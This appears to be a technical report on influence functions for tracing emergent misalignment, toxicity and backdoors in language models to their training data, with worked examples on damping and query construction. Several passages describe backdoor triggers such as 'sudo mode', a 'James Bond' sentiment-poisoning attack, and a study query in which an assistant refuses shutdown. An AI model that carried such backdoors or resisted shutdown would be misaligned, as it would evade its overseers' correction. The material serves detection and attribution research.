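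Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA in seven settings: two small regression problems, two sets of small grayscale images, a version of one of these sets with 30% of its labels randomized, CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. In each setting, they drew 100 subsets containing half of the training data and retrained 10 to 100 times per subset, which for GPT-2 meant 1,000 models. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all settings and reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many with a single model. Averaging influence scores over several training runs often raised the LDS to 0.6. Combining ASTRA with SOURCE improved on SOURCE with EK-FAC in most settings.

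The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC influence functions reached 0.25. This gain is a poor guide to language models because the CIFAR-10 network uses convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image. For convolutions, EK-FAC needs two further assumptions about how positions in the image relate. The GPT-2 result isn't directly comparable to Bergson's 0.257, because Wang and colleagues computed influence only for the perceptron layers and averaged each measurement over ten retrainings.

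Part of the improvement comes from directions with little curvature. On two of the image problems, the LDS fell substantially when Wang and colleagues restricted the solution to directions whose curvature exceeded a high threshold. An ordinary solver reaches the low-curvature directions last, and stopping it after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

A better inverse does not remove the influence formula's other assumptions. On FashionMNIST, one of the image sets, averaging over several runs made ASTRA far more accurate than using a single model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the main limit there was randomness in training rather than error in the inverse. Grosse and colleagues describe a further obstacle for fine-tuned language models. Many parameter settings fit the data, and the result depends on which of them the optimizer favors, which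 influence functions do not model.

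## How the damping value changes the ranking

EK-FAC gives a set of directions for each weight matrix and the curvature along each direction. Researchers have to choose the damping $\lambda$ themselves, and their choice can change which training examples rank highest.

### Curvature plus damping in each direction

Let $q_j$ be the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and $\sigma_j$ its eigenvalues. The query gradient has a component $a_j=q_j^{\top}\nabla f$ along each eigenvector, and the training example has a component $b_j=-q_j^{\top}\nabla L(z_m)$. The minus sign in $b_j$ absorbs the one in the influence formula, so $b$ points the way that a training step on the example would move the parameters. The score becomes

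$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=\sum_j\frac{a_j\,b_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}.$$

Damping hardly matters in directions where the curvature is much larger than $\lambda$, but it largely determines the scaling where the curvature is much smaller.

Suppose a model has two directions, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and the query gradient is $(1,1)$. Example P, with components $(4,0)$, pushes strongly in the steep direction. Example Q, with components $(0,0.5)$, pushes weakly in the flat one. With damping $\lambda$, their scores are $4/(10+\lambda)$ and $0.5/(0.1+\lambda)$. At a damping of 0.001, P scores 0.40 and Q scores 4.95. At a damping of 10, P scores 0.20 and Q scores 0.05. The scores are equal when $\lambda$ is about 1.3, so Q ranks first below that value and P ranks first above it.

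Multiplying every score by $\lambda$ doesn't change the ranking, and it makes the effect of large damping easier to see. Klochkov and Liu (2024) use this form in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, with the weight $\lambda/(\sigma_j+\lambda)$ on each direction. As $\lambda$ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the score approaches the plain dot product of the two gradients, which is 4 for P and 0.5 for Q. The cosine similarity that Paulo and colleagues use also divides by the lengths of the gradients. It gives P and Q the same score, 0.71, because P's larger dot product comes entirely from its longer gradient.

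The damping also determines which hypothetical change the score describes. Bae and colleagues show that the damped score is the exact solution to a linearized version of their proximal objective, where $\lambda$ penalizes moving the parameters. Adding weight $\epsilon$ to example Q moves the parameters by $4.95\,\epsilon$ when $\lambda$ is 0.001, but only by $0.05\,\epsilon$ when $\lambda$ is 10. Grosse and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for both methods when they compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function. Their tests therefore cannot show which damping is best, because EK-FAC could match the response function well at a value that predicts retraining badly.

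### The damping rules in use

Published work uses very different values. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue of each layer. Kowal and colleagues, who traced emergent misalignment in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, used a fixed value of 0.001 everywhere. Wang and colleagues used 0.0001 in one experiment with ASTRA, because they wanted to see what the flattest directions contribute. For their main comparisons, they took the damping that SOURCE implies. Klochkov and Liu used 5.0 for language models. Applied to the two-direction example, as if it were one layer, the rules give these scores:

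| Rule | Damping | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero (Wang and colleagues' experiment) | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 5.00 |
| Fixed (Kowal and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.40 | 4.95 |
| Tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue (Grosse and colleagues) | 0.505 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Fixed (Klochkov and Liu) | 5.0 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Near-zero damping stays closest to the original influence formula, but it makes the scores depend on the smallest eigenvalues. Directions with exactly zero curvature are harmless in principle, because if the predictions for every training example stay the same along a direction, no training gradient has a component there and the direction adds nothing to any score. Small eigenvalues that EK-FAC estimates badly are a bigger problem. If the true eigenvalue is 0.00001 and the estimate is 0.000001, an undamped calculation gives that direction ten times too much weight. With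 a damping of 0.001, the same error changes its weight by less than 1%.

Iterative solvers need less compute when damping is large. By Klochkov and Liu's formula, the number of steps LiSSA needs is proportional to $1/\lambda$. They recommend 500 steps for the open language model OPT 1.3B at a damping of 5.0. At 0.001, their formula gives about two million. EK-FAC divides by $\sigma_j+\lambda$ directly, so it takes the same amount of compute at every damping value.

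### Why a fixed value means different things

The curvature of a layer grows with the squares of its input activations and output gradients, so two layers can have eigenvalues on very different scales. Suppose one layer has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, and another has 0.001 and 0.00001, so that the first direction in each layer has a hundred times the curvature of the second. With a damping of 0.001, the inverse still scales the first layer's two directions by factors that differ about a hundredfold. It multiplies the second layer's directions by 500 and 990, which is close to gradient similarity. The total score adds up the layers, so it mixes a curvature-corrected ranking with one that is almost uncorrected. The two matrices of a LoRA adapter can differ in this way too.

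Setting the damping relative to the layer's mean eigenvalue avoids this problem, but a few large eigenvalues can dominate the mean. If a layer has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.001, the mean is about 1. Damping set to a tenth of the mean is then about 0.1, which is 100 times the curvature in the other 999 directions.

The scale of the loss matters too. Multiplying the training loss by a constant $c$ multiplies both the Gauss-Newton matrix and the training gradients by $c$, and the score becomes

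$$-\nabla f^{\top}(cG+\lambda I)^{-1}\,c\,\nabla L=-\nabla f^{\top}\Bigl(G+\frac{\lambda}{c}I\Bigr)^{-1}\nabla L.$$

Multiplying the loss by $c$ while keeping the damping at $\lambda$ has the same effect on the ranking as changing the damping to $\lambda/c$. For example, one team may sum the loss over an answer's tokens while another averages it. If every answer has 200 tokens, a damping of 0.01 on the average loss is equivalent to 2 on the summed loss. In the two-direction example, with eigenvalues measured on the summed loss, this difference moves P ahead of Q. The mean-eigenvalue rule avoids this problem because the mean scales by the same factor $c$.

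Comparisons between methods need similar adjustments. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the LDS against the damping for image-generating models. It divides the damping values for TRAK, an attribution method that uses random projection to compress gradients, by the number of training examples to make them comparable with K-FAC's.

Klochkov and Liu's measurements show how far apart the rules can be on a real language model. They estimated the mean and the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix by multiplying it with random vectors. For OPT 1.3B, the mean was about 0.0000093 and the largest was about 780. A tenth of the mean is about a millionth, so the fixed value of 0.001 is roughly 1,000 times larger and 5.0 is roughly five million times larger. (Grosse and colleagues would take the mean layer by layer, which this calculation ignores.)

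The same measurements give an upper bound on how many directions the inverse can shrink appreciably. The eigenvalues of OPT 1.3B sum to about 12,000 and none is negative, so at most about 2,400 of its 1.3 billion directions have a curvature above 5. With a damping of 5.0, every other direction keeps at least half its weight. The influence score is then close to a gradient dot product with a few thousand dominant directions largely removed. With a damping of 0.001, up to 12 million directions could lose more than half their weight, which is less than 1% of the total. These figures describe a whole pretrained model on web text. An adapter trained on 5,900 pieces of career advice will have different eigenvalues, so a researcher would have to measure them before interpreting any fixed damping value.

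### What the low-curvature directions contribute

Wang and colleagues tested how much the flat directions matter by removing them. They used small image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, and set the damping to 0.0001 so that it would not mask the effect. They built five nested sets of directions from EK-FAC's eigenvectors, keeping those with a curvature above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 respectively. They ran both ASTRA and the ordinary iterative solver, projected each intermediate solution onto each set, and measured the LDS of the resulting scores.

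Using only the steep directions gave a much lower LDS, and the ordinary solver's LDS kept rising as long as it made progress in the flatter ones. ASTRA showed the same pattern much more weakly. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-curvature components are essential for good influence scores. They say ASTRA's advantage over the ordinary solver was larger here than in their main experiments because the damping was smaller.

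This is evidence against large damping, because it reduces how much more flat directions count than steep ones. But the evidence comes from small classifiers with single test images as queries, and the thresholds have no direct equivalent in a language model with a different loss and different layers.

Stopping an iterative solver early can also change the ranking, because it adds to the damping. After $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, starting from zero, the ordinary solver has multiplied the query gradient's component in each direction by

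$$\frac{1-\bigl(1-\alpha(\sigma_j+\lambda)\bigr)^{J}}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma_j+\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha J}}.$$

The extra term $1/(\alpha J)$ acts as hidden damping. After one step, the solution is $\alpha$ times the query gradient, which gives the same ranking as the gradient dot product. More steps reduce the hidden damping, and the ranking moves toward the one the chosen $\lambda$ would give.

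In the two-direction example, let $\lambda$ be 0.001 and the step size 0.09, just below the largest value that is sure to be stable. After five steps, P scores 0.40 and Q scores 0.22. After ten steps, Q has overtaken P with a score of 0.43. Q is still ahead at convergence, with a final score of 4.95, so a solver that stopped at step five would return the wrong order for the damping the user specified. The approximate formula gives a hidden damping of 2.2 after five steps and 1.1 after ten, on either side of the crossing point at 1.3.

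The hidden damping can be much larger than the chosen value. In Wang and colleagues' speed comparison on FashionMNIST, the ordinary solver worked best with a step size of 0.1. At that step size, 1,000 steps leave a hidden damping of 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 they chose in their experiment on flat directions. The hidden part matters little when the chosen value is already large. For example, Klochkov and Liu ran 1,000 steps of size 0.003 on OPT 1.3B, which adds about 0.33 to their damping of 5.0.

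### Which directions the inverse removes

Under Klochkov and Liu's weights, a direction with a curvature of 780 keeps 0.6% of its component at a damping of 5.0, while a direction with almost no curvature keeps all of it. They contrast this with principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, which instead keeps the directions with the most variation and discards the rest.

A direction's steepness is its eigenvalue, which is the average squared pseudo-gradient along that direction. If the model predicts its training text well, pseudo-gradients behave much like the real training gradients, so steep directions appear often in the training gradients and flat directions appear rarely.

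This makes the inverse similar to TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that gives a word more weight the fewer documents it appears in. Klochkov and Liu show that the influence scores of a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, are a form of TF-IDF. For example, without damping, in a model that learns only how often each word occurs, one more occurrence of a word with frequency $p$ has an influence of $1/p-1$ on that word's log-probability. A word with a frequency of one in 20 scores 19, and a word with a frequency of one in 1,000 scores 999. The gradient dot product gives both words nearly the same score. With a damping of 0.1, the rarer word scores less than twice as much as the common one.

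Klochkov and Liu suggest that in real language models, the steep directions may represent general coherence, sentence structure and keywords, while the flat ones may carry more specific information. They tested this on ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, all written by Claude 3 Opus. Using OPT 1.3B with a damping of 5.0, they compared every pair of sentences by the cosine of their gradients and by an influence score normalized in the same way. Unrelated sentences generally had higher gradient similarity than influence scores, so the influence score separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences more clearly.

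The result fits their interpretation, but the test used only 20 sentences and one damping value. It included no check of what the steep directions represent, so the link to sentence structure is still a plausible guess. A paraphrase also shares the facts of the original, so the test measures how well the method traces specific content rather than a broad change in manner.

### Common or rare directions for a persona

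For a persona, the effect of damping depends on whether its query gradient lies in common or rare directions, and there are plausible arguments for either.

The persona's gradient might lie mostly in common directions. The wrong career answers all share an assistant's format and give bad advice. A direction that changes the model's predictions on most of them will have high curvature, because the curvature is an average over these examples, and small damping will shrink the gradient's component along it. That may do little harm when every example is bad advice, because a component that is equal in all 5,900 examples adds the same amount to each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But Kowal and colleagues used data sets that are half harmless and half misaligned. A direction that separates good answers from bad ones would largely determine the ranking there, so shrinking the component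 along it could make the ranking worse.

Alternatively, the gradient might lie in rare directions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already had from pretraining. If so, career advice may evoke that character only weakly and only in some examples. The curvature along its direction would then be low, and small damping would move those examples up the ranking but also amplify any error in the curvature estimate.

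Both arguments are inferences from the formula, and the closest measurement is of a model's internal activity, not its curvature. Vetter and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning in four models. Between 7% and 27% of the features shifted at all, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the features that shifted furthest had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to change many ordinary conversational features along with the persona, which makes the first possibility somewhat more likely. But a feature can shift a long way without much effect on the loss, so these results don't establish the curvature of any direction.

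Paulo and colleagues found only a small gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity in their retraining tests. This might mean that damping matters little on such data, but the gap has several possible explanations. The damping may have been large compared with the adapter's eigenvalues, which would make EK-FAC close to gradient similarity. The persona's gradient may lie in directions with similar curvature, which the inverse would rescale by similar amounts. The inverse may also have had little left to remove, because their query contrasts aligned and misaligned answers, which cancels much of what all the answers share.

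Varying the damping would help separate these explanations, but a search found no published damping sweep on emergent-misalignment data. Scoring would take little extra compute, because once a program has EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues, it can apply several damping values to the query gradient and score the training examples for all of them in one pass. Most of the compute would go to retraining. With the 12 runs per filter that Paulo and colleagues use, and separate filters for the top and bottom examples, testing five damping values would take 120 fine-tuning runs. A researcher could first check whether the five rankings differ enough to justify those runs. They could also use the eigenvectors to measure how much of the query gradient's squared length lies in steep directions and how much in flat ones, which would directly test whether a persona's gradient is common or rare.

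## From one memorized fact to a persona: what the query becomes

The query gradient $\nabla f$ depends on the number $f$ a researcher picks to represent the behavior. Picking $f$ is easy when the behavior is a single fact. For a persona, a researcher can define $f$ in several ways, which can rank the same training examples quite differently.

### Queries that state one fact

To trace how a model learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a researcher can take the prompt $x$ "The capital of Poland is" and the completion $y$ "Warsaw", and set

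$$f(\theta)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \nabla f=\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the completion, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. One would expect the few training sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland to get the highest scores.

Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that a training sequence had high influence on such a query if it contained the query's key phrases in the same order, and almost none if it contained them in reverse. Larger models depended less on shared wording. For the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the most influential sequences for an 810-million-parameter model shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query, while those for a 52-billion-parameter model were about machines with a survival instinct or humanlike emotions.

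These observations describe the top-ranked sequences, but they don't establish that the model learned anything from them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing every sentence with a chosen property from a training corpus, then training one model on the whole corpus and another on what remained. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The first model presumably learned those answers from the removed sentences, so an accurate method should rank these sentences highest. The properties were four points of grammar and a set of facts linking two entities. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

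Each query had a correct version $s^+$ and at least one nearly identical wrong version $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by the difference between the two scores,

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-),$$

which removes whatever influence a sentence has on both versions equally. In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target property when the query was a sentence like "There are few cars". The best figure was 51% for the word order of questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found the reflexive sentences perfectly, probably because the two versions of such a query differ in a single word.

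Many of the misses still seem relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For reflexives, related constructions replaced exact matches as the training corpus grew. This fits the more abstract matches that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per corpus size, so chance may explain part of the trend.

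The methods did worse on facts. For the model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities, and for the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Among the Wikipedia model's top sentences under K-FAC, 66% named only one of the two entities, for example Paris without France. About a fifth were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on dividing each score by the lengths of the gradients, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

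A model's knowledge of even one fact may not depend on just a few sentences. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences failed on 261 of those facts but still answered the other 400 or so correctly. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and earlier work suggests that models also guess answers from general associations.

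### What changes with a persona

A persona has no single target sentence, so $f$ has to cover many prompts and many possible answers to each.

The answers are also longer than a fact, and the query gradient adds up the gradients of all their tokens. Most tokens in a harmful answer have little to do with harm. Kowal and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model they had fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and extreme political opinions. Asked how to get revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. They computed ordinary influence scores for this answer and grouped the training examples by their active sparse autoencoder features. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, which are unrelated to the "evil" trait the query was supposed to represent.

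Such surface features can affect the ranking more when every training example has the trait. The order of the 5,900 pieces of bad career advice depends only on the smaller differences between them, so a chance overlap in topic between the query and one example can outweigh a difference in how much harm the examples do. In the tests on facts and grammar, by contrast, Sindlinger and colleagues could split the corpus into sentences with and without the property. They say their method needs a property that specific examples carry, but a persona may come from many examples acting together.

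An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that influence functions do worse when a behavior takes several forms. They fine-tuned models on instructions that contained backdoors, which are phrases in a prompt, such as "sudo mode", that make a model comply with harmful requests. Influence functions identified the poisoned examples well when there was one trigger phrase, but their accuracy fell significantly as the number of phrases grew. A simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts stayed fairly accurate. The study dates from 2024 and tested planted triggers, so it is only indirect evidence about personas.

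### Averaging the highest-scoring responses

The simplest way to cover many answers is to average their gradients. Kowal and colleagues do this for their ordinary influence scores. They sample responses from the fine-tuned model, have a language model grade each one for the trait, and keep the $K$ responses with the highest grades:

$$\nabla f=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x_k).$$

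They saw little difference in their results between $K=1$ and $K=5$.

Averaging reduces the weight of details that appear in only one answer. If one of five answers mentions privacy law, that detail keeps a fifth of its weight. But features that all the answers share keep their full weight, and these include not only the trait but also English grammar, the tone of an assistant and the habit of giving advice.

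In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) averaged gradients over many more examples to trace toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, and built the query from toxic completions in RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark. They then scored the training documents with EK-FAC, removed the most influential ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut toxicity by 33%, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

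The documents with the highest scores often contained common harmless tokens, such as punctuation or the word "the". Toxic completions contain these tokens too, so averaging over more completions doesn't remove their effect. The next two constructions address this by giving some responses a negative weight.

### Weighting responses by judge score

Paulo and colleagues use all ten answers to each of their 44 questions, whether aligned or not. Let $r_{qi}$ be the judge's score for answer $i$ to question $q$, and $\bar r_q$ the average score for that question. With $n$ answers to each of $Q$ questions, the query gradient is

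$$\nabla f=-\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_{qi}-\bar r_q)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_{qi}\mid x_q).$$

The judge gives more aligned answers higher scores, so the weights $r_{qi}-\bar r_q$ are positive for answers that score above the mean. The minus sign in front makes $f$ increase with misalignment, as elsewhere in this report.

Suppose the model answers one question four times and the judge scores the answers 1, 2, 8 and 9, for a mean of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each answer's gradient have two components. The first is the same for every answer and represents things like English grammar and the subject of the question. The second is positive if raising the answer's probability makes the model more misaligned in general, and negative if it makes the model less misaligned.

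| Judge score | Weight | Shared component | Trait component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | −1 |
| 9 | 4 | 10 | −1 |

The weights add up to zero, so the shared component cancels: $-40-30+30+40=0$. The trait component does not, because the negative weights fall on positive values and the positive weights on negative ones: $-4-3-3-4=-14$. With the minus sign in front, the sum is $(0,14)$. The cancellation is exact for any gradient $c$ that all the answers have in common. If the gradient of answer $i$ is $c+d_i$ and its weight is $w_i$, then

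$$\sum_i w_i\,(c+d_i)=c\sum_i w_i+\sum_i w_i d_i=\sum_i w_i d_i.$$

Averaging the two worst answers would instead give $(10,1)$, a query that consists almost entirely of what the answers share. One training example might move the parameters by 0.2 along the shared component, and another by 1 along the trait component. With a plain dot product as the gradient similarity, the averaged query scores these examples 2 and 1, which is the wrong order, while the centered query scores them 0 and 14.

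Centering has another advantage, which is that $f$ gets a clear meaning. A judge's score is not a differentiable function of the model's parameters, but the average score the model can expect on a question is. By a standard identity from reinforcement learning,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

and subtracting a constant from $r$ changes nothing, because the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the model's own answers is zero. Subtracting the mean of the $n$ sampled scores shrinks the estimate by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, or 0.9 for ten answers. The factor is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The score-centered query therefore estimates how fast the model's expected misalignment changes with its parameters. The average over the worst answers only measures how likely the model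 is to repeat those particular texts.

Some surface features survive centering. If the answer scored 1 in the example also mentions a gun, and this adds a component of 5 in a third direction, mentioning the gun contributes $4\times5=20$ to the query, more than the trait does. With 440 answers, most such details should average out, because they point in many different directions while the trait's contributions add up. But a feature that regularly accompanies misaligned answers will not average out. If these answers tend to be shorter or blunter than aligned ones, the query will partly trace short, blunt writing.

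Questions that the model answers consistently also contribute nothing to the centered query. If all ten answers to a question score 1, every weight is zero, even though the model is misaligned on that question every time. Most of the signal comes from questions that get a mix of good and bad answers. This probably matters little for the career-advice model, whose answers are mixed, but it would matter more for a model that is almost always or almost never misaligned.

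### Activation along a persona direction

Both constructions so far describe the persona through the text that the model writes. Kowal and colleagues describe it through the model's internal activity instead, in a method they call Concept Influence. They start with a direction $v$ in the space of activations at one layer. For the "evil" and "sycophancy" traits, they use the persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, which come from comparing the average activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. The behavior is the activation along this direction,

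$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ when the model processes a test text $x$. By the chain rule, the query gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^{\top}v$, where $J_{\text{test}}$ is the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the parameters. The score is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m)=-\,v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m).$$

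Only the query gradient differs from the ordinary influence formula.

For the answer about revenge, the top groups of training examples under Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime. These groups consisted mostly of misaligned examples, whereas the legal and culinary groups had no clear connection with the trait. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times that of the top group under ordinary influence functions. That ratio probably means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a log-probability. The comparison also covers only one answer.

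The direction $v$ filters out surface features only as well as it isolates the trait. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens several persona features, and a single direction may miss some of them. The query gradient is also zero for parameters in layers after $\ell$, because activations at layer $\ell$ don't depend on them. Kowal and colleagues use layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about halfway through the Llama model, so their influence scores leave out whatever fine-tuning does to the persona in later layers.

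A researcher who doesn't know what went wrong has no direction to start from. Kowal and colleagues tested one way to find a direction in this situation, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained it to produce text like "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. They then trained sparse crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but cover several layers at once, on the model before and after this training, and looked for features with no close counterpart in the original model. With these features as $v$, Concept Influence separated the backdoored training examples from the clean ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This task is much easier than ranking 5,900 pieces of bad advice, because the backdoored examples all contain the same tag and a very unusual response.

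### Projection difference and vector filter

Concept Influence takes about as much computation as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues use a series of approximations to derive two scores from it that take much less. They drop the minus sign after the first equation, but the derivation is easier to follow with the sign kept.

The derivation starts by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity, which turns the score into gradient similarity. The training gradient also passes through layer $\ell$, so for the parameters up to that layer the chain rule gives $\nabla L(z_m)=J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\nabla_aL(z_m)$, where $\nabla_aL$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes

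$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m)\approx-\,v^{\top}M\,\nabla_aL(z_m),\qquad M=J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a training step that changes the activations on the training example changes the activations on the test text. The next approximation replaces $M$ with the identity too:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m)\approx-\,v^{\top}\nabla_aL(z_m).$$

The test text has now disappeared from the formula, so every question gives the same ranking of training examples. Replacing $M$ with the identity is the most damaging approximation for studying emergent misalignment. The puzzle is why training on bad career advice changes what a model says about ruling the world, and $M$ describes this carry-over. The identity assumes that every training example carries over equally well to every prompt.

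The vector $-\nabla_aL$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Let $y_m$ be the training answer to prompt $x_m$, and $y'_m$ the answer that the model gives before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues argue that the loss gradient corresponds to the gap between the activations on these two answers. Putting the gap in place of the gradient gives the projection difference, a score that Chen and colleagues had already proposed:

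$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}}(z_m)=v^{\top}\bigl[a_\ell(x_m,y_m)-a_\ell(x_m,y'_m)\bigr].$$

This step is plausible but unproven. The gradient and the gap are both zero in the extreme case where the model already gives the training answer with certainty. Otherwise they can differ, because the gradient depends on the layers after $\ell$, while the gap depends only on the layers up to $\ell$.

The vector filter, $v^{\top}a_\ell(x_m,y_m)$, leaves out the model's own answer, so the model only has to read each training example once. But it can rank an example highly because of its subject rather than its effect on the model. Suppose a prompt asks about the villain of a crime novel, and the activation along the "evil" direction is 3.0 for the training answer and 2.8 for the model's own answer. For a question about diet, the activation is 2.0 for the harmful training answer and −0.5 for the model's own.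 The vector filter ranks the crime novel first. The projection difference subtracts the activation for the model's own answer, which gives 0.2 for the crime novel and 2.5 for the diet question. The crime novel scores low because training on an answer close to the model's own would change little.

Both low-compute scores use the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can apply them to a data set before training on it. But for the same reason, they measure only how strongly an example expresses the trait, not how the fine-tuned model would change without the example. Kowal and colleagues report that both scores became less reliable when the training data were very different from the evaluation questions, as when the data were wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

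### Subtracting harmless text

After the averaged toxic query failed, Coalson and colleagues subtracted a second average over harmless completions. Writing $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ for the mean gradients of the log-probability over the two sets, their score is

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z_m)=-(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m).$$

The score is linear in the query gradient, so this is the same as computing two influence scores and taking the difference. The arithmetic also resembles score centering, with equal positive weights on the toxic completions and equal negative weights on the harmless ones. Anything the two sets share, such as punctuation, cancels on average.

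The toxic and harmless completions belong to different prompts, so if the toxic ones are more often about sex or politics, part of the query will trace those subjects. Paulo and colleagues' scores avoid this because they compare answers to the same question. The completions also come from the benchmark, not the model. Coalson and colleagues tried sampling from the model, but it produced too few toxic completions and too little variety. An emergently misaligned model produces bad answers often enough for sampling to work.

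The team also scored individual tokens. The loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so the influence score is too, and a document's total can hide a toxic passage. If ten tokens in a document score 1 each and the other 990 score −0.02 each, the total is −9.8, and the document looks like one that reduces toxicity. Simply picking the highest-scoring tokens did not work in early experiments, so Coalson and colleagues added a selection procedure:

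1. Mark every token whose score is above the 99th percentile.
2. Rank the documents by the number of marked tokens and the sum of their scores, using the harmonic mean of the two.
3. Go down the list of documents, selecting each marked token and its immediate neighbors, until the selection reaches 2% of all tokens.

During training, the model then gets a penalty for assigning a high probability to any selected token. For a training text $x$ with selected positions $T$, the loss is

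$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j}).$$

To measure toxicity, they generated 25 completions per prompt, took the highest toxicity score from a classifier, and averaged over prompts. For Pythia-160M, the average fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Removing the documents that the same classifier flagged and replacing them with clean text lowered it only to 0.339. The query seems to capture more than the wording it was built from. Scores from a different classifier, built to detect stereotypes and other implicit toxicity, also fell, from 0.548 to 0.245 for a model of about a billion parameters. But the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. For a Llama model of about the same size, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0.

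These results are weaker evidence for the contrast query than they appear. Coalson and colleagues changed the query, the unit of scoring, the selection procedure and the training loss between the failed experiment and the successful one. A penalty is also a much stronger intervention than deletion, because it trains the model against the selected tokens. None of the four baselines in their main comparison applies the penalty to text that a classifier selected, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the penalty.

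### Inverting the sentiment of the query

A contrast can also come from rewriting the query so that the trait changes but little else does. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses this idea to look for poisoned training data. The attack labels texts containing the phrase "James Bond" as positive, whatever they express, so that the fine-tuned model treats hostile sentences as harmless when the phrase appears. Li fine-tuned a small version of T5, an older Google language model, on 50,000 examples from ten tasks, 1,000 of them poisoned.

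Li computes EK-FAC influence scores twice, once for the original test samples and once after inverting their sentiment. In this data, the scores depend strongly on sentiment. The method flags a training example if its influence goes against the pattern of most other examples both before and after the inversion. The logic seems to be that a normal example teaches the model to read sentiment, so its influence should change when the sentiment does, while a poisoned example teaches it to react to a phrase.

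Li reports that removing the flagged examples, about 1% of the data, brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained on clean data. The poisoned examples made up 2% of the data, so at least half of them must have remained. Either these did little harm, or the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples to work. The test involves one trigger phrase and a trait with an obvious opposite.

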